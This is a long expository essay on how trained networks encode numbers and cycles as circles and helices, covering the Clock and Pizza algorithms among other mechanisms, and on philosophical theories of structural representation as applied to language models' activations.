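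The trained network relied on five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On a circle with frequency k, the number a is at k × a × 360/113 degrees, so a frequency of 1 would put the numbers in their usual order. At frequency 14, successive numbers are 44.6° apart, and the closest points on the circle represent numbers that differ by 8.

The network combined the angles by the Clock algorithm and gave each possible answer c a score close to a weighted sum, over the five frequencies, of

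cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

If the circles have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5, because every cosine is 1. An answer that is one too high scores about −2, and the best wrong answers, which are off by 16, score 2.6. On a single circle with frequency 1, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998 out of 1, which leaves almost no margin for error.

Using several circles is a compromise between one circle and 113 separate directions. If all the encodings have the same overall size, the two closest are 0.06 apart on one circle and 0.98 apart across the network's five circles, which take only ten dimensions. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies that define these circles, the network did no better than chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, its performance improved slightly.

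*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reproduced the result for modulus 113 and extended the analysis to other groups. The number of circles can vary with training. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks that added modulo 31 also relied on a small set of frequencies, but those trained with one learning rule used more of them than those trained with the standard rule.

### The Pizza algorithm

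Networks can also use the same kind of circle in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained transformers to add modulo 59. In some of the transformers, they fixed the attention so that it weighted both numbers equally, whatever the numbers were. This removed one way for the network to multiply its inputs, and the Clock algorithm requires that multiplication.

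These networks used the Pizza algorithm instead, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On a clock face, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°, so their midpoint is at 210°. Doubling this gives 420°, which is 60° past a full turn. That is the position of 2, which equals 8 + 6 modulo 12.

The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The score for an answer c shows the same weakness:

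|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between successive numbers. The Clock's score has only the second factor. The first factor shrinks towards zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle.

In one network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the scores from each circle, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula. The network used several circles to make up for the Pizza formula's weakness with numbers that are nearly opposite each other on a circle. On its three main circles, successive numbers were 17, 3 and 44 places apart. Two numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite each other on the first circle, but only 116° apart on the second. The network answered 32.8 percent of the sums correctly with one circle and 91.4 percent with all three.

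Zhong and colleagues then varied attention strength and network width. Networks with stronger attention tended to use the Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched to it. Some networks formed lines or more complicated curves instead of circles, and still added perfectly. Only 34 percent of the successful one-layer networks counted as circular, and 6 to 12 percent of the deeper ones. But the criterion was strict, because the first four principal components all had to be almost pure waves.

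In 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations* disputed the division between Clock and Pizza. Each input corresponds to an angle, so the set of all input pairs forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Modular addition maps this torus to a circle by adding the angles. According to the paper, both kinds of network compute this map in steps, which differ much less between them than Zhong and colleagues had thought.

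The argument depends on first-layer neurons, most of which respond to a wave in a plus a wave in b. If both waves have the same phase in every neuron, the activations depend only on the sum of the two points on the circle, and these sums fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the activations keep the sine and cosine of both angles and form a torus in four dimensions. Adding the two cosines together and the two sines together flattens the torus into the disc.

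The phases mostly matched across hundreds of networks, whether or not the attention was fixed. One of the Clock networks that Zhong and colleagues published also had the disc. The torus appeared in simpler networks that received the two numbers' embeddings side by side.

The shared disc is a substantial finding because it contradicts the account in which a Clock network adds the angles before this layer. The shared map from torus to circle is less surprising, since it is modular addition described geometrically, and any network that adds correctly must compute it. Zhong and colleagues had also found that the score for the correct answer in their Clock network depended much less on the difference between the two inputs, so the two networks may share an early shape and still process it differently.

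### Why use a circle at all

Giving each number its own direction would keep the numbers furthest apart, and networks that sort inputs into unrelated classes often do something similar. Late in training, their classes tend to form a simplex, in which every pair is equally far apart, a tendency called neural collapse. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) explains why networks trained on modular addition use circles instead.

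They compare a circle with a simplex on two measures. The first is the loss, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the correct answers. For 97 classes at a typical setting, the loss is about 0.24 higher with a circle, and this difference hardly grows as classes are added. The second is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Under their assumptions, this penalty is proportional to √(2K) for a circle of K classes and √(K(K − 1)) for a simplex. With 97 classes, these expressions equal 13.9 and 96.5.

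The circle is better overall if the penalty's strength is more than about 0.24/82.6, or 0.003. For twelve classes, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.026, roughly nine times as high. Saving dimensions is therefore a better reason to use a circle for a large domain than for the months or the days of the week.

This comparison explains why the numbers lie in a plane, but not their order, because a circle with the numbers in random order would do equally well. The order comes from addition. Tan and colleagues show that if the network adds the two embeddings and reads the angle of the sum, the best arrangement is an evenly spaced circle with any frequency. Their plot of the trained embeddings shows the numbers in the usual order only after relabelling. The theory considers only one circle and the simplex, so it doesn't explain why the network Nanda and colleagues studied used five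 circles.

Networks may also learn to add before the circle becomes visible. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, measured how much networks' answers violated rules such as x + y = y + x. Networks began to answer unseen sums correctly once these violations fell below a rough threshold. In most cases the circle became visible only later, when the embeddings had collapsed into fewer dimensions. A network trained without weight decay also reached perfect accuracy.

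However, a circle can exist before a plot shows it. Nanda and colleagues found that the mechanism based on their five frequencies grew gradually, well before accuracy on unseen sums jumped. The two results are compatible if adding requires the waves but can work without everything else being removed from the activations.

### Why text favours the slowest circle

Modular addition doesn't favour any frequency. If a + b = c modulo 113, then 14a + 14b = 14c too, so multiplying every number by 14 turns the addition table into itself. Nothing in the full table distinguishes the usual order from the order on the frequency-14 circle, so which frequency a network uses depends on accidents such as its random starting weights.

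Text doesn't have this symmetry. Multiplying the months' numbers by five would turn January and February, which often appear together, into May and October, which rarely do. Because co-occurrence falls as the interval between months grows, the slowest wave is the strongest, and it puts the months in calendar order. Other statistics can produce a reordered circle. Those of Bach's chorales, for example, can produce the circle of fifths, which places each of the twelve pitches at seven times its usual angle.

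The calendar order of the months in language models is therefore better evidence of what the models learned from text than of how they do arithmetic.

### Different codes behind the same behaviour

Networks that do the same task equally well can use codes that don't resemble each other. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to repeat a list of up to nine symbols, each chosen from 30. The networks read one symbol at a time and had to store the whole list in a single activation of 48 to 1,024 numbers. Even the smallest network repeated 95 percent of the lists perfectly.

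The largest networks gave each position in the list its own set of directions. When the researchers swapped the part of the activation for one position, the symbol there changed as expected in 91 percent of tests on networks with 512 numbers in their activations, and in all tests on those with 1,024. The swap never worked in the two smallest networks.

The small networks used scale to encode each symbol's position in the list. A symbol had the same direction wherever it appeared, but each successive symbol was stored at a smaller scale. To repeat the list, the network output the largest symbol, subtracted it and moved on to the next. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. Edits based on it changed the intended symbol 83 to 87 percent of the time.

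This code is obviously useful in small networks, which don't have room for a separate direction for every combination of symbol and position. But the same edits worked about 95 percent of the time in the largest networks, which do have separate directions, so a successful edit doesn't rule out another description of the code. The task was also simple, and Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers.

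Language models seem to have more in common. Fu and colleagues found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined, including several that aren't transformers, and in older word embeddings. But similar waves don't guarantee a similar code. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had a stronger wave of period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text. Yet a linear probe could read the last digit from the transformer's embeddings and did no better than chance on the LSTM's.

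Suppose a network represented each number below 100 by the sum of its digits. Numbers ending in 4 would have a higher average digit sum than numbers ending in 3, so the values would contain a wave of period 10. But 14, 23, 32 and 41 would all have the value 5, and nothing could recover their last digits from it. Fu and colleagues prove that the wave is necessary but not sufficient for reading the remainder with a linear probe, because variation among numbers with the same remainder can obscure it.

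Another experiment replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to how common it is. The waves remained, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. The waves can therefore come from the frequencies of numbers alone, while a readable last digit requires information from context. The network's design matters too, since adding residual connections, which let information skip past layers, was enough to make the last digit readable from an LSTM. Models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters all had almost perfectly readable remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, so convergence can be strong when the text and the design are suitable.

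Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, looked for convergence in how models represent ordinary words. They compared 23 models from six families, using a measure that ignores rotation and overall size and compares only the relations among activations. For about 1,000 words, they recorded how each word's activation moved when they replaced a neutral prompt with one about, for example, the feelings the word evokes. The movements differed from word to word, but the relations among them were similar across models. The relations in one model also helped to predict movements in another for words left out of the comparison.

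Models that scored higher on a broad test of knowledge were more similar to Qwen2.5-32B, the most capable model. The correlation was 0.78, while the correlation with model size was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply have better training data. The results are evidence against the view that each model arranges its concepts arbitrarily, but models trained on similar text could share an arrangement even if other arrangements would work equally well.

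### What later layers can undo

One general argument is that a network's behaviour can't determine the geometry of its activations, because later layers can undo any invertible change. Suppose an invertible matrix T changes the activation x to Tx. If the next layer's weights change from W to WT⁻¹, the result is WT⁻¹Tx = Wx, the same as before.

T could change the distances between days without affecting the output, for example by stretching the calendar circle into a long ellipse. But it can't turn the calendar circle into the tripled one, because an invertible linear transformation of a plane either keeps the order of points around the centre or reverses it. A linear probe trained to predict the seven days' positions on the calendar circle from their positions on the tripled circle would explain none of the variance, because the two circles' coordinates are uncorrelated over a whole week.

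The difference affects what a later layer can read directly. On the calendar circle, Saturday and Sunday are neighbours, so a straight line can separate the weekend from the working days. On the tripled circle, Thursday and Tuesday lie between Saturday and Sunday on one side, and Friday, Wednesday and Monday lie between them on the other. No straight line can separate the weekend from the working days there, so the network would need a non-linear step or another source of the information.

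If each day has its own direction, a matrix can rearrange the days in any way, and the next layer's weights can undo the rearrangement. The argument from invertibility is therefore strongest for codes that use many dimensions and much weaker for a circle in a plane.

Invertibility also doesn't guarantee that the next step can read the code. Csordás and colleagues trained linear probes and small neural networks to recover the whole list at once from a small network's activation, and both failed. A decoder that produced one symbol at a time, and received each symbol as input before producing the next, succeeded. The activation contained the whole list, but recovering it required decoding the symbols in sequence.

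In a transformer, all later layers read from the same residual stream, so each would need to compensate for a change in encoding. These layers also rescale each activation vector according to its length before using it. Only rotations and reflections preserve every length, and they also preserve every distance. A different geometry would therefore usually require further changes to the network, though training could still produce a network with those changes.

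Some geometries are also harder for the next layer to read. If T shrinks the circle to a tenth of its size, the next layer needs weights ten times as large to produce the same output, and those weights also amplify any noise added after the shrinking by a factor of ten. Weight decay penalises larger weights, so training is less likely to produce such a geometry, even though the network could compute the same answers with it.

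## What structural-resemblance theories of representation require

On a street map of Madison, Wisconsin, each point stands for a place, and the distances between points are proportional to the distances between places. This resemblance explains why the map helps visitors find their way, but it isn't enough to make it a map of Madison. If another town happened to have the same layout, the map would fit that town just as well. The map would still be of Madison, because its makers surveyed Madison and printed the name on the cover.

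Philosophers who defend structural representation argue that the states of a brain or a neural network can represent things without being labeled, partly by sharing the structure of those things. They call whatever carries the content a vehicle, whether it is a dot of ink, a firing neuron or an activation.

Structure can determine what some parts of a map represent. If a map of England labels London, gives a scale and marks north, an unlabelled dot's distance and direction from London determine which place it represents. By contrast, suppose someone prints a list of names and announces that larger type means a taller person. The type sizes match the heights, but they represent heights because of the announcement.

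The philosopher Nicholas Shea defines a structural representation as one in which a relation among the vehicles represents a relation among the things they stand for. The list and the map both meet this definition, but the correspondence helps determine what is represented only on the map. The content claim requires this stronger condition.

### Exact and partial correspondence

In 1991, Chris Swoyer defined structural representation by this match between relations. He thought the match was important because it lets people reason about the representation and apply their conclusions to its subject. For example, someone can find the distance between two towns by measuring it on a map instead of walking it.

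More formally, let V be a relation among vehicles and H a relation among things in the world. A structural correspondence is a function f from vehicles to things such that, for every pair of vehicles v₁ and v₂,

V(v₁, v₂) if and only if H(f(v₁), f(v₂))

On a map, V could be "within 5 cm of" and H "within 5 km of".

If f pairs vehicles with things one-to-one and leaves nothing out on either side, the correspondence is an isomorphism. That is too strict for most representations. A partial isomorphism matches only some of the parts, as when a map leaves out the trees. A homomorphism preserves the relations without requiring one-to-one pairing. Shea's version allows several vehicles to stand for the same thing, as when several neurons represent one place.

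In *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation*, Maley defines the function in the opposite direction, from the things represented to the vehicles that represent them, so several things can share a vehicle. He imagines a thermometer for 0 to 100 °C whose column moves only in one-centimetre steps. It has 101 possible heights for infinitely many temperatures, so the mapping can't be an isomorphism. A small rise in temperature may not move the column, but the column rises only if the temperature has risen.

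### From resemblance to use

The main theories differ in what they require besides a structural correspondence. Robert Cummins's 1996 version requires the least. He described a driverless car steered by a pin in a slotted card. As the wheels turn, they pull the card past the pin, and each bend in the slot turns the car. The car can't sense the walls, but it gets through a maze if the slot has the same shape as the route. Cummins accepted that a structure like this represents everything with the same structure, so the slot would represent every route of that shape.

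Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie avoid this result by holding that what a structure represents depends on how the system uses it to guide behaviour. On their account, the two-metal strip in a thermostat is a structural representation because it bends further as the room warms. Its curvature might also follow air pressure, but it represents temperature because the thermostat uses it to control a furnace.

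Paul Churchland applied a similar idea to neural networks, arguing that relations among a trained network's internal states reflect relations in its task, and that its processing is sensitive to them. *Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023), a thesis supervised by O'Brien and Opie, tested this on small networks. Networks that sorted colours arranged them consistently, in a way that matched human judgements of colour. Networks that recognised faces each arranged their categories differently, and did not always place intuitively similar ones together. The colour results show that training can produce a correspondence that nobody built in, but a defender of a rival theory could accept this and still deny that the correspondence determines what the network's states represent.

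William Ramsey asked what a component must do to function as a representation, which he called the job description challenge. In his view, maps and models meet it because a system can use them as stand-ins for their subjects, but receptors, which respond to a condition and trigger a reaction, don't. Facchin's *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* gives the example of a gun's firing pin. The pin's position is good evidence of whether someone has pulled the trigger, and guns contain firing pins for that reason, yet the pin doesn't represent the trigger.

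Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, define use causally. A system exploits a correspondence if making it more or less accurate would make the system more or less successful. They argue that when a rat looks for food in a maze, its brain determines where it goes, but its success also depends on how well its inner map matches the maze. If the map and the maze change together, the rat takes a different route and still finds the food. This is their answer to the worry that the brain alone could explain the rat's success, since the only way to change the map is to change the brain.

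They add that more resemblance helps only up to a point. A very detailed map takes longer to use, and a model that fits past observations too closely predicts new ones badly.

Shea's 2018 account is more specific about the processing. For a correspondence to determine content, it must meet three conditions:

- Later processing is systematically sensitive to V, so that the relation has the same kind of effect whichever vehicles it holds between.
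- H and the things it relates matter to the system's task.
- The correspondence directly helps to explain how the system performs that task.

The first condition excludes a look-up table that stores a separate response to each vehicle. A similar distinction applies to a model's month circle, where the model might use the points only as labels or might also use their order. Randy Gallistel, who developed a similar theory for animal learning in 1990, was more permissive and accepted correspondences that exist only because of how a system interprets its symbols. Shea objects that this lets any set of responses create a relation among the symbols, even if the processing never relates one symbol to another.

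### Place cells in the rat

A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. In a rat exploring a square box, one cell might fire in the top right corner and another halfway down the left side. Together, the cells give an accurate record of where the rat is.

On Shea's account, a rat doesn't have a structural representation of space just because each of certain cells in its brain stands for a place. The rat can learn to press a lever when one of these cells fires without using any relation between that cell and the others. The cells' positions in the brain don't provide the required structure either, because neighbouring cells don't stand for neighbouring places.

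Co-activation might be the relation that matters. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, and when the rat is resting, the cells fire in sequences that correspond to routes. Some sequences repeat routes the rat has already taken. Others occur before it sets off and lead towards places where it has found or seen food.

If the rat planned by running through several of these sequences and choosing the shortest, it would be using co-activation as a substitute for nearness. V would be the relation "activates next" and H the relation "is close to", and the match between them would help explain how the rat reaches food from many starting points. Correlation would determine which place each cell represents, and co-activation would determine which places the rat represents as close together. A new cell that didn't respond to any location could still come to represent one through its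 links to the other cells, like the unlabelled dot on the map of England.

It is less certain that rats plan this way than that the sequences exist. Elisabeth Camp distinguished three ways place cells might be used, and Shea agrees that calling them a map requires more detail about the processing. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski describe, as a thought experiment, a test that would help. Researchers would distort the co-activation pattern for a maze that a rat already knows, then check whether its navigation got worse in proportion to the distortion.

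The honeybee's dance shows that a correspondence can be obvious without meeting Shea's conditions. Similar dances indicate similar directions to nectar. But on the standard description, a bee deciding where to fly follows one dance and doesn't compare it with others, so its processing doesn't use the relations between dances. Shea calls the dances an organised system of signs. The organisation is still useful, because a slightly inaccurate dance sends the bee roughly the right way.

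### Correspondences are cheap

Any collection of things has a structural correspondence with any other collection of the same size. The mathematician Max Newman made this point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know the physical world only through its structure. We can pair the vehicles with the things they represent in any way we like, and then define the relation V as holding between two vehicles whenever the relation H holds between their partners.

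Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. If a relation is just a set of ordered pairs, three items have nine possible pairs and therefore 2⁹, or 512, possible relations. Each relation among the predators has a counterpart among the calls. This includes the relation "usually found higher off the ground than", although nothing suggests that monkeys learn anything about height from the calls.

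Nelson Goodman similarly argued that any two things are alike in some respect, so saying they are alike is uninformative until someone specifies the respect.

Defenders reply by limiting which relations count. Maley accepts only those that follow the natural order of magnitudes, from less to greater. If a column stood at 12 cm for 0 °C, 44 cm for 1 °C and 5 cm for 2 °C, one could still define a relation among the heights that matched the order of the temperatures. Maley excludes that relation because it ignores which heights are greater.

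Shea instead asks which relations the system responds to and which ones matter for its task. Vervet calls aren't structural representations because the monkeys don't respond to relations between calls. The pebbles on a parade ground correspond to the towns of India under some mapping, but no traveller could use them to navigate. Exploitable correspondences are rare and useful, so Shea's account is a good answer to Newman's objection that structural correspondences are too easy to find.

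However, it also gives use a much larger role than resemblance was supposed to have. Critics point out that detector theories appeal to use as well, and ask what resemblance still contributes. In the rat's case, the answer would be that the planning process relies on relations between cells and would choose bad routes if those relations didn't match the layout of the box. Resemblance therefore contributes substantially, but only in a system that processes relations.

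### Direction and error

Resemblance alone doesn't make one thing represent another. If a map is isomorphic to a city, the city is also isomorphic to the map, but the city doesn't represent the map. Two copies of the map resemble each other more closely than either resembles the city, yet neither copy represents the other. Mauricio Suárez holds that scientific representation must have a direction, as from map to city, and must be able to support inferences about its subject.

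This objection refutes the view that representation is simply resemblance, but the later theories require more than resemblance. Shea sets different conditions for the two sides of the correspondence. The rat's processing has to be sensitive to relations among the place cells, while relations among the places have to matter for finding food. The cells represent the places, and not the reverse, because the rat uses the cells to get around the box and nothing uses the places as a guide to the cells.

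Error is a harder problem for structural-resemblance theories. A map of Madison that puts a bridge on the wrong street still represents Madison, though inaccurately. But if a map has its content because it matches a city, an inaccurate map should have no content, or should represent some other city that it matches better.

Structural-resemblance theories usually let something other than the current match determine what a structure represents. Correlation determines which place each place cell represents, and co-activation between cells represents nearness because using it that way succeeded in the past. If an experimenter then puts a wall between two neighbouring places, the cells for those places still activate each other, so the rat represents a short route that no longer exists.

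Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also treat resemblance as a matter of degree, so a partly wrong map can explain partial success. This allows for ordinary mistakes but leaves open how inaccurate a structure can become before it stops representing its subject.

### Maps and detectors

Alex Morgan argued that structural representations are no different in function from detectors. A thermostat's bimetallic strip is a standard example of a detector, but its possible shapes also have the same order as the possible temperatures. If this shared order is enough for structural representation, the strip is a structural representation just as a map is.

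Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply by imagining the strip's responses rearranged so that its shape at 33 °C is closer to its shape at 17 °C than to its shape at 34 °C. The thermostat can work as before, provided that each shape still switches the furnace correctly, so the order of the shapes was irrelevant to its success. But scrambling the places on a map would make the map useless for planning a route.

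Structural-resemblance theories also distinguish representations from detectors by what controls behaviour. Someone who knows a route well can respond to each landmark as it appears, going left at the church and right at the second crossing. A stranger with satellite navigation relies on the device's stored map to anticipate what comes next. People can also use such a map to plan a trip they never take, whereas a detector only responds to its surroundings. These theories require the stored map to resemble the territory as well as guide behaviour.

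Other critics extend Morgan's argument with a series of spring scales. The first spring stretches by a centimetre for each full gram and doesn't move in between. The next responds only to every two grams, and later springs are coarser still, until the last moves only at 100 kg and is therefore a simple detector for heavy objects. Every spring preserves the order of weights at some level of detail, so they conclude that a detector is just a very coarse structural representation.

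They add that success doesn't separate the two either. A frog catches flies only if the cell that triggers its tongue fires when flies are present, so breaking that match would harm the frog just as a distorted map harms the rat.

The springs are convincing evidence that the correspondence itself has no sharp boundary. But rearranging the strip tests whether a system relies on the order of its states, and neither a spring with only two states nor the frog's cell has an order of neighbours to scramble. Both examples weaken the claim that only structural representations help to explain success, but systems that use relations among many states still differ from systems that don't.

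Facchin makes a stronger objection, using the account he considers most demanding, which Gładziejewski developed separately. It requires a component to resemble its subject, guide action, operate when disconnected from it, and allow the system to detect errors. Facchin argues that some receptors meet all these requirements. Since he thinks receptors merely relay causal influence, he concludes that structural representations do too.

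The argument depends on the premise that no receptor is a representation. Someone who accepts Gładziejewski's requirements could conclude instead that a few unusual receptors are representations. Maley reports that Facchin has since disavowed the argument because it failed to distinguish between different kinds of structural representation, of which Facchin now identifies at least four.

Artiga (2026) connects this dispute to a larger one about whether cognitive science needs representations. Sceptics say that ordinary theories trivialise the idea of representation by applying it to simple detectors, and some philosophers turned to structural representation for a stricter standard. Artiga doubts that it can provide one.

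### Structural representation as analog representation

Maley argues that structural representation is analog representation under another name. In an analog representation, some magnitude rises or falls with the quantity it represents, down to a certain resolution. For example, the column in a liquid thermometer gets higher as the temperature rises. A digital thermometer changes from "14" to "15", but neither pattern of digits is physically greater than the other.

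Maps and photographs can resemble what they represent in more than one dimension. In a black-and-white photograph, positions in the picture match positions in the scene, and the brightness at each point matches the light there. A shopping-centre map that marks only the shops' locations has no scale of brightness, but the distances and directions between its marks still match those between the shops.

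On Maley's definition, analog representations don't have to be continuous. A second hand that ticks once a second is analog because its angle increases with elapsed time, even though it never points between two ticks. Similarly, the lack of meaningful points between weekdays wouldn't by itself prevent their circle from being a structural representation. But the definition uses an order from less to greater, while weekdays and hours repeat, so applying it to a cycle requires some adjustment, such as measuring how far a clock's hand has turned since midnight.

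Maley counts a thermometer as a structural representation because the possible heights of its liquid match the possible temperatures. Shea doesn't, because for him a structural representation has parts that the system uses together, and a thermometer shows only one height at a time. Much of this disagreement is about what to call a single reading from an ordered scale. Maley also leaves aside what makes something a representation, so he explains what kind of representation a map is but not why it represents anything.

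### Content without shared structure

The word "dog" represents dogs without resembling them, and the digit 7 represents a larger number than the digit 4 does without being a larger mark. Several theories of content explain such cases without appealing to any structure shared by a representation and what it represents.

Causal and informational theories start from what a vehicle reliably indicates. As Facchin explains, Fred Dretske first required the vehicle V to make its subject T certain (P(T|V) = 1). This makes error difficult to explain. If a frog's cell fires at both flies and small pellets, its firing makes only "fly or pellet" certain. The cell would therefore represent "fly or pellet", and firing at a pellet would not be an error. Dretske later required V only to make T more probable, but added that the system must have acquired V because it indicates T.

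That addition makes the theory partly teleological, meaning that it appeals to a function. If the cell's function is to help the frog catch flies, firing at a pellet is an error. Ruth Millikan's theory also relies on functions, and under it the honeybee's dance has content whether or not any bee compares dances. Vervet calls fit these theories well, since each call can work independently of the rest.

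In functional-role theories, a state gets its content from how it interacts with other states. The word "and" means what it does because people who accept "it is cold and wet" also accept "it is cold". Someone understands "seven" partly by treating it as the answer to "three plus four". The sounds and shapes of the words don't have to resemble anything. For numbers, functional-role and structural-resemblance theories are similar, because the inferences that give "seven" its role match the number's arithmetic relations.

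Sentences also differ from maps in how they combine their parts. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, a discussion of Shea's later work, uses the example of contour lines. Closely spaced lines represent a steep slope, so a mapmaker can't also use their spacing to represent rainfall. Language doesn't have this restriction, since the same grammatical form can express that Cardiff is east of Swansea or that it is richer than Swansea.

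These theories don't have to compete to explain every vehicle. A child who hears "one", "two" and "three" as unrelated sounds can't use any correspondence between the words and the numbers. Once the child has memorised the sequence, each word brings the next to mind, and this relation matches the step from one number to the next. The child can then use the sequence to count, even though the sounds are still arbitrary.

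## The argument from matching shape to structural representation

A defender of structural representation can argue from the shape of a model's activations to what they represent, using five premises:

1. The activations have the same arrangement as the domain.
2. The relation that makes them match, such as distance or angle, is a natural one that nobody chose just to produce the match.
3. Later processing is sensitive to that relation.
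4. The model succeeds at its task because the relation matches the domain.
5. What the relation matches is the domain itself, not the text about it or the notation for it.

If all five premises are true, the match helps explain what the activations represent, which is the content claim. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies Shea's theory to language models. Williams calls premise 3 causal sensitivity and premise 4 success relevance. Williams also raises the problem behind premise 5, that many of these models have learned only from text.

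| Premise | Weekday circle | Number helix | Character-count curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Arrangement | Holds: Gupta and colleagues found the days in calendar order | Holds: Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula also worked for numbers left out of the fit | Holds: Gurnee and colleagues found similar activations for neighbouring counts |
| 2. Natural relation | Holds: distances in the full activation space give the order | Mostly holds: shuffled numbers don't work, but the choice of periods partly assumed decimal notation | Holds: distances between average activations give the order |
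| 3. Sensitivity | Not shown: *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that Llama-3.1-8B adds ordinary numbers instead | Partly shown: a few neurons compute with number circles, but steering had to enlarge the circles tenfold | Well supported: attention heads align each count with a slightly larger line width |
| 4. Success | Not shown | Partly shown: erasing the shapes lowers accuracy, but nobody has scrambled the order | Fairly well supported: the comparison of count and width requires the order |
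| 5. Domain | Doubtful: co-occurrence in text predicts the same circle | Doubtful: in models trained on addition, the written base determined the periods | Holds: the domain is itself a property of text |

### How to measure a match

Whether two arrangements match can depend on the measure. Townsend trained 105 small networks to recognise ten people's faces, then compared how the networks arranged the average activations for the ten people. One measure correlates the distances between these averages in one network with the corresponding distances in another. The average correlation was 0.07, so by this measure the arrangements had almost nothing in common.

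A measure Churchland proposed gave 0.94 for the same networks. It averages the relative differences between corresponding distances, |AB − A′B′| / (AB + A′B′), and subtracts the average from 1. But this score is high whenever all the distances are roughly equal. If every distance in both networks is between 9 and 11, the score is at least 0.9, even if the similarities between faces in one network are unrelated to those in the other.

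*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) discusses a similar problem in large models. In 2024, Huh and colleagues found that larger models are more alike in which inputs they represent as similar, and suggested that the models are converging on the structure of reality. But in 2026 Gröger and colleagues proved that chance matches also become more common as models grow. When they corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared. Weekdays, integers and character counts are less vulnerable to this problem, because each has a standard order that researchers didn't have to choose.

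### Whether later layers use the relation

Even a natural relation may make no difference to the system. Shea imagines that a person's neurons differ slightly in colour, and that the colours happen to match some relation among things in the world. The colours don't represent that relation, because nothing in the brain responds to them.

Williams points out that to establish premise 3, an experiment has to show that the model responds to relations between activations, not just that changing one activation changes the output. The interventions of Engels and colleagues on the weekday circle don't show this, since they would have worked equally well with the days in scrambled order.

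Williams cites a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick as an example of more relevant evidence. When a model was about to answer "Poland", adding a particular vector to its activation changed the answer to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector also tended to change other country answers to their capitals. This suggests that the model uses a relation that all the pairs share. But the vector could instead trigger later layers to look up each capital separately. It also had no effect in 37 percent of cases.

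In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues that transformers are well suited to using relations between activations. The inner product in an attention head makes the relation between two activations directly affect the output. Mallory contrasts this with a recurrent network that compresses its input into a single activation and has no operation for comparing two activations.

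The attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that compare the character count with the line width are a good example, but some definitions of structural representation treat comparing a count with a width differently from comparing two counts. In *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, Shea calls a family of representations organised if similar vehicles stand for similar things. This isn't enough for structural representation, which he defines as requiring the relation between vehicles to have content too.

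Shea's example of organisation without structural representation is a neuron that adds. Two neurons fire faster the more objects they represent, and a third fires at the sum of their rates. The circuit gives the right total because firing rates match numbers, but the relation between the first two rates doesn't represent anything. By this standard, even proof that a model adds on the helix with the Clock algorithm would show only that its number representations are organised. The character counts alone are likewise only organised. A count and a width together are a better candidate for structural representation, because the attention head responds to their alignment, which indicates that the line is nearly full.

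Maley would accept the adding neurons as structural representations, since he counts any ordered scale that matches a quantity. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* also questions Shea's restriction and notes that Gallistel's definition doesn't require the relation to have content. Premise 4 relies on premise 3 only in the sense that a model needs the order of its activations to succeed, and the disagreement doesn't affect whether that is true.

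### What the match has to explain

A system may respond to a relation among its states that matches many things at once. Williams imagines that distances among the states of a frog's brain happen to match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. That match can't explain how the frog catches flies, even if the frog's brain responds to the distances among its own states.

A direct test of premise 4 is to make the match better or worse and see whether performance changes accordingly. In a 2023 experiment of this kind, described by Williams, Chen and colleagues trained probes to read the coordinates of cities from two language models. They then moved each city's activation closer to or further from the position the probe associated with its true location. Moving it away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while moving it closer helped slightly. No published experiment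 has done the same for weekdays or character counts.

The result also depends on what counts as success. On Shea's account, a system's task is whatever its training or evolution reinforced. Training on raw text reinforces likely continuations, whereas later training on human ratings can reinforce true answers. Williams imagines Poland moving its capital to Kraków before most writers notice. "Warsaw" would then be the wrong answer to a question about Poland's capital but still the best prediction of the next word. Chen and colleagues judged their models by true geography, though training had reinforced only text prediction.

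A model trained only to predict text could still rely on a match between its activations and the world. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the correct capitals and then adjust its answer. To find out whether a model relies on a match with the world or with text, Williams suggests looking for cases where the two differ. "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital. Researchers could move the activations towards the structure of the world in one test and towards the statistics of text in another. The model relies on whichever match improves its performance more.

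The years of the twentieth century would suit this test, because their curve in word embeddings has kinks at the world wars that the calendar lacks. Character counts are the strongest of the three cases, but the number of characters in a line is a fact about text, so they don't help to show that language models represent anything outside text.

### Content without the circle

The weekday activations could represent the days even if the argument from their shape fails. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property of its input. The activations must contain information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

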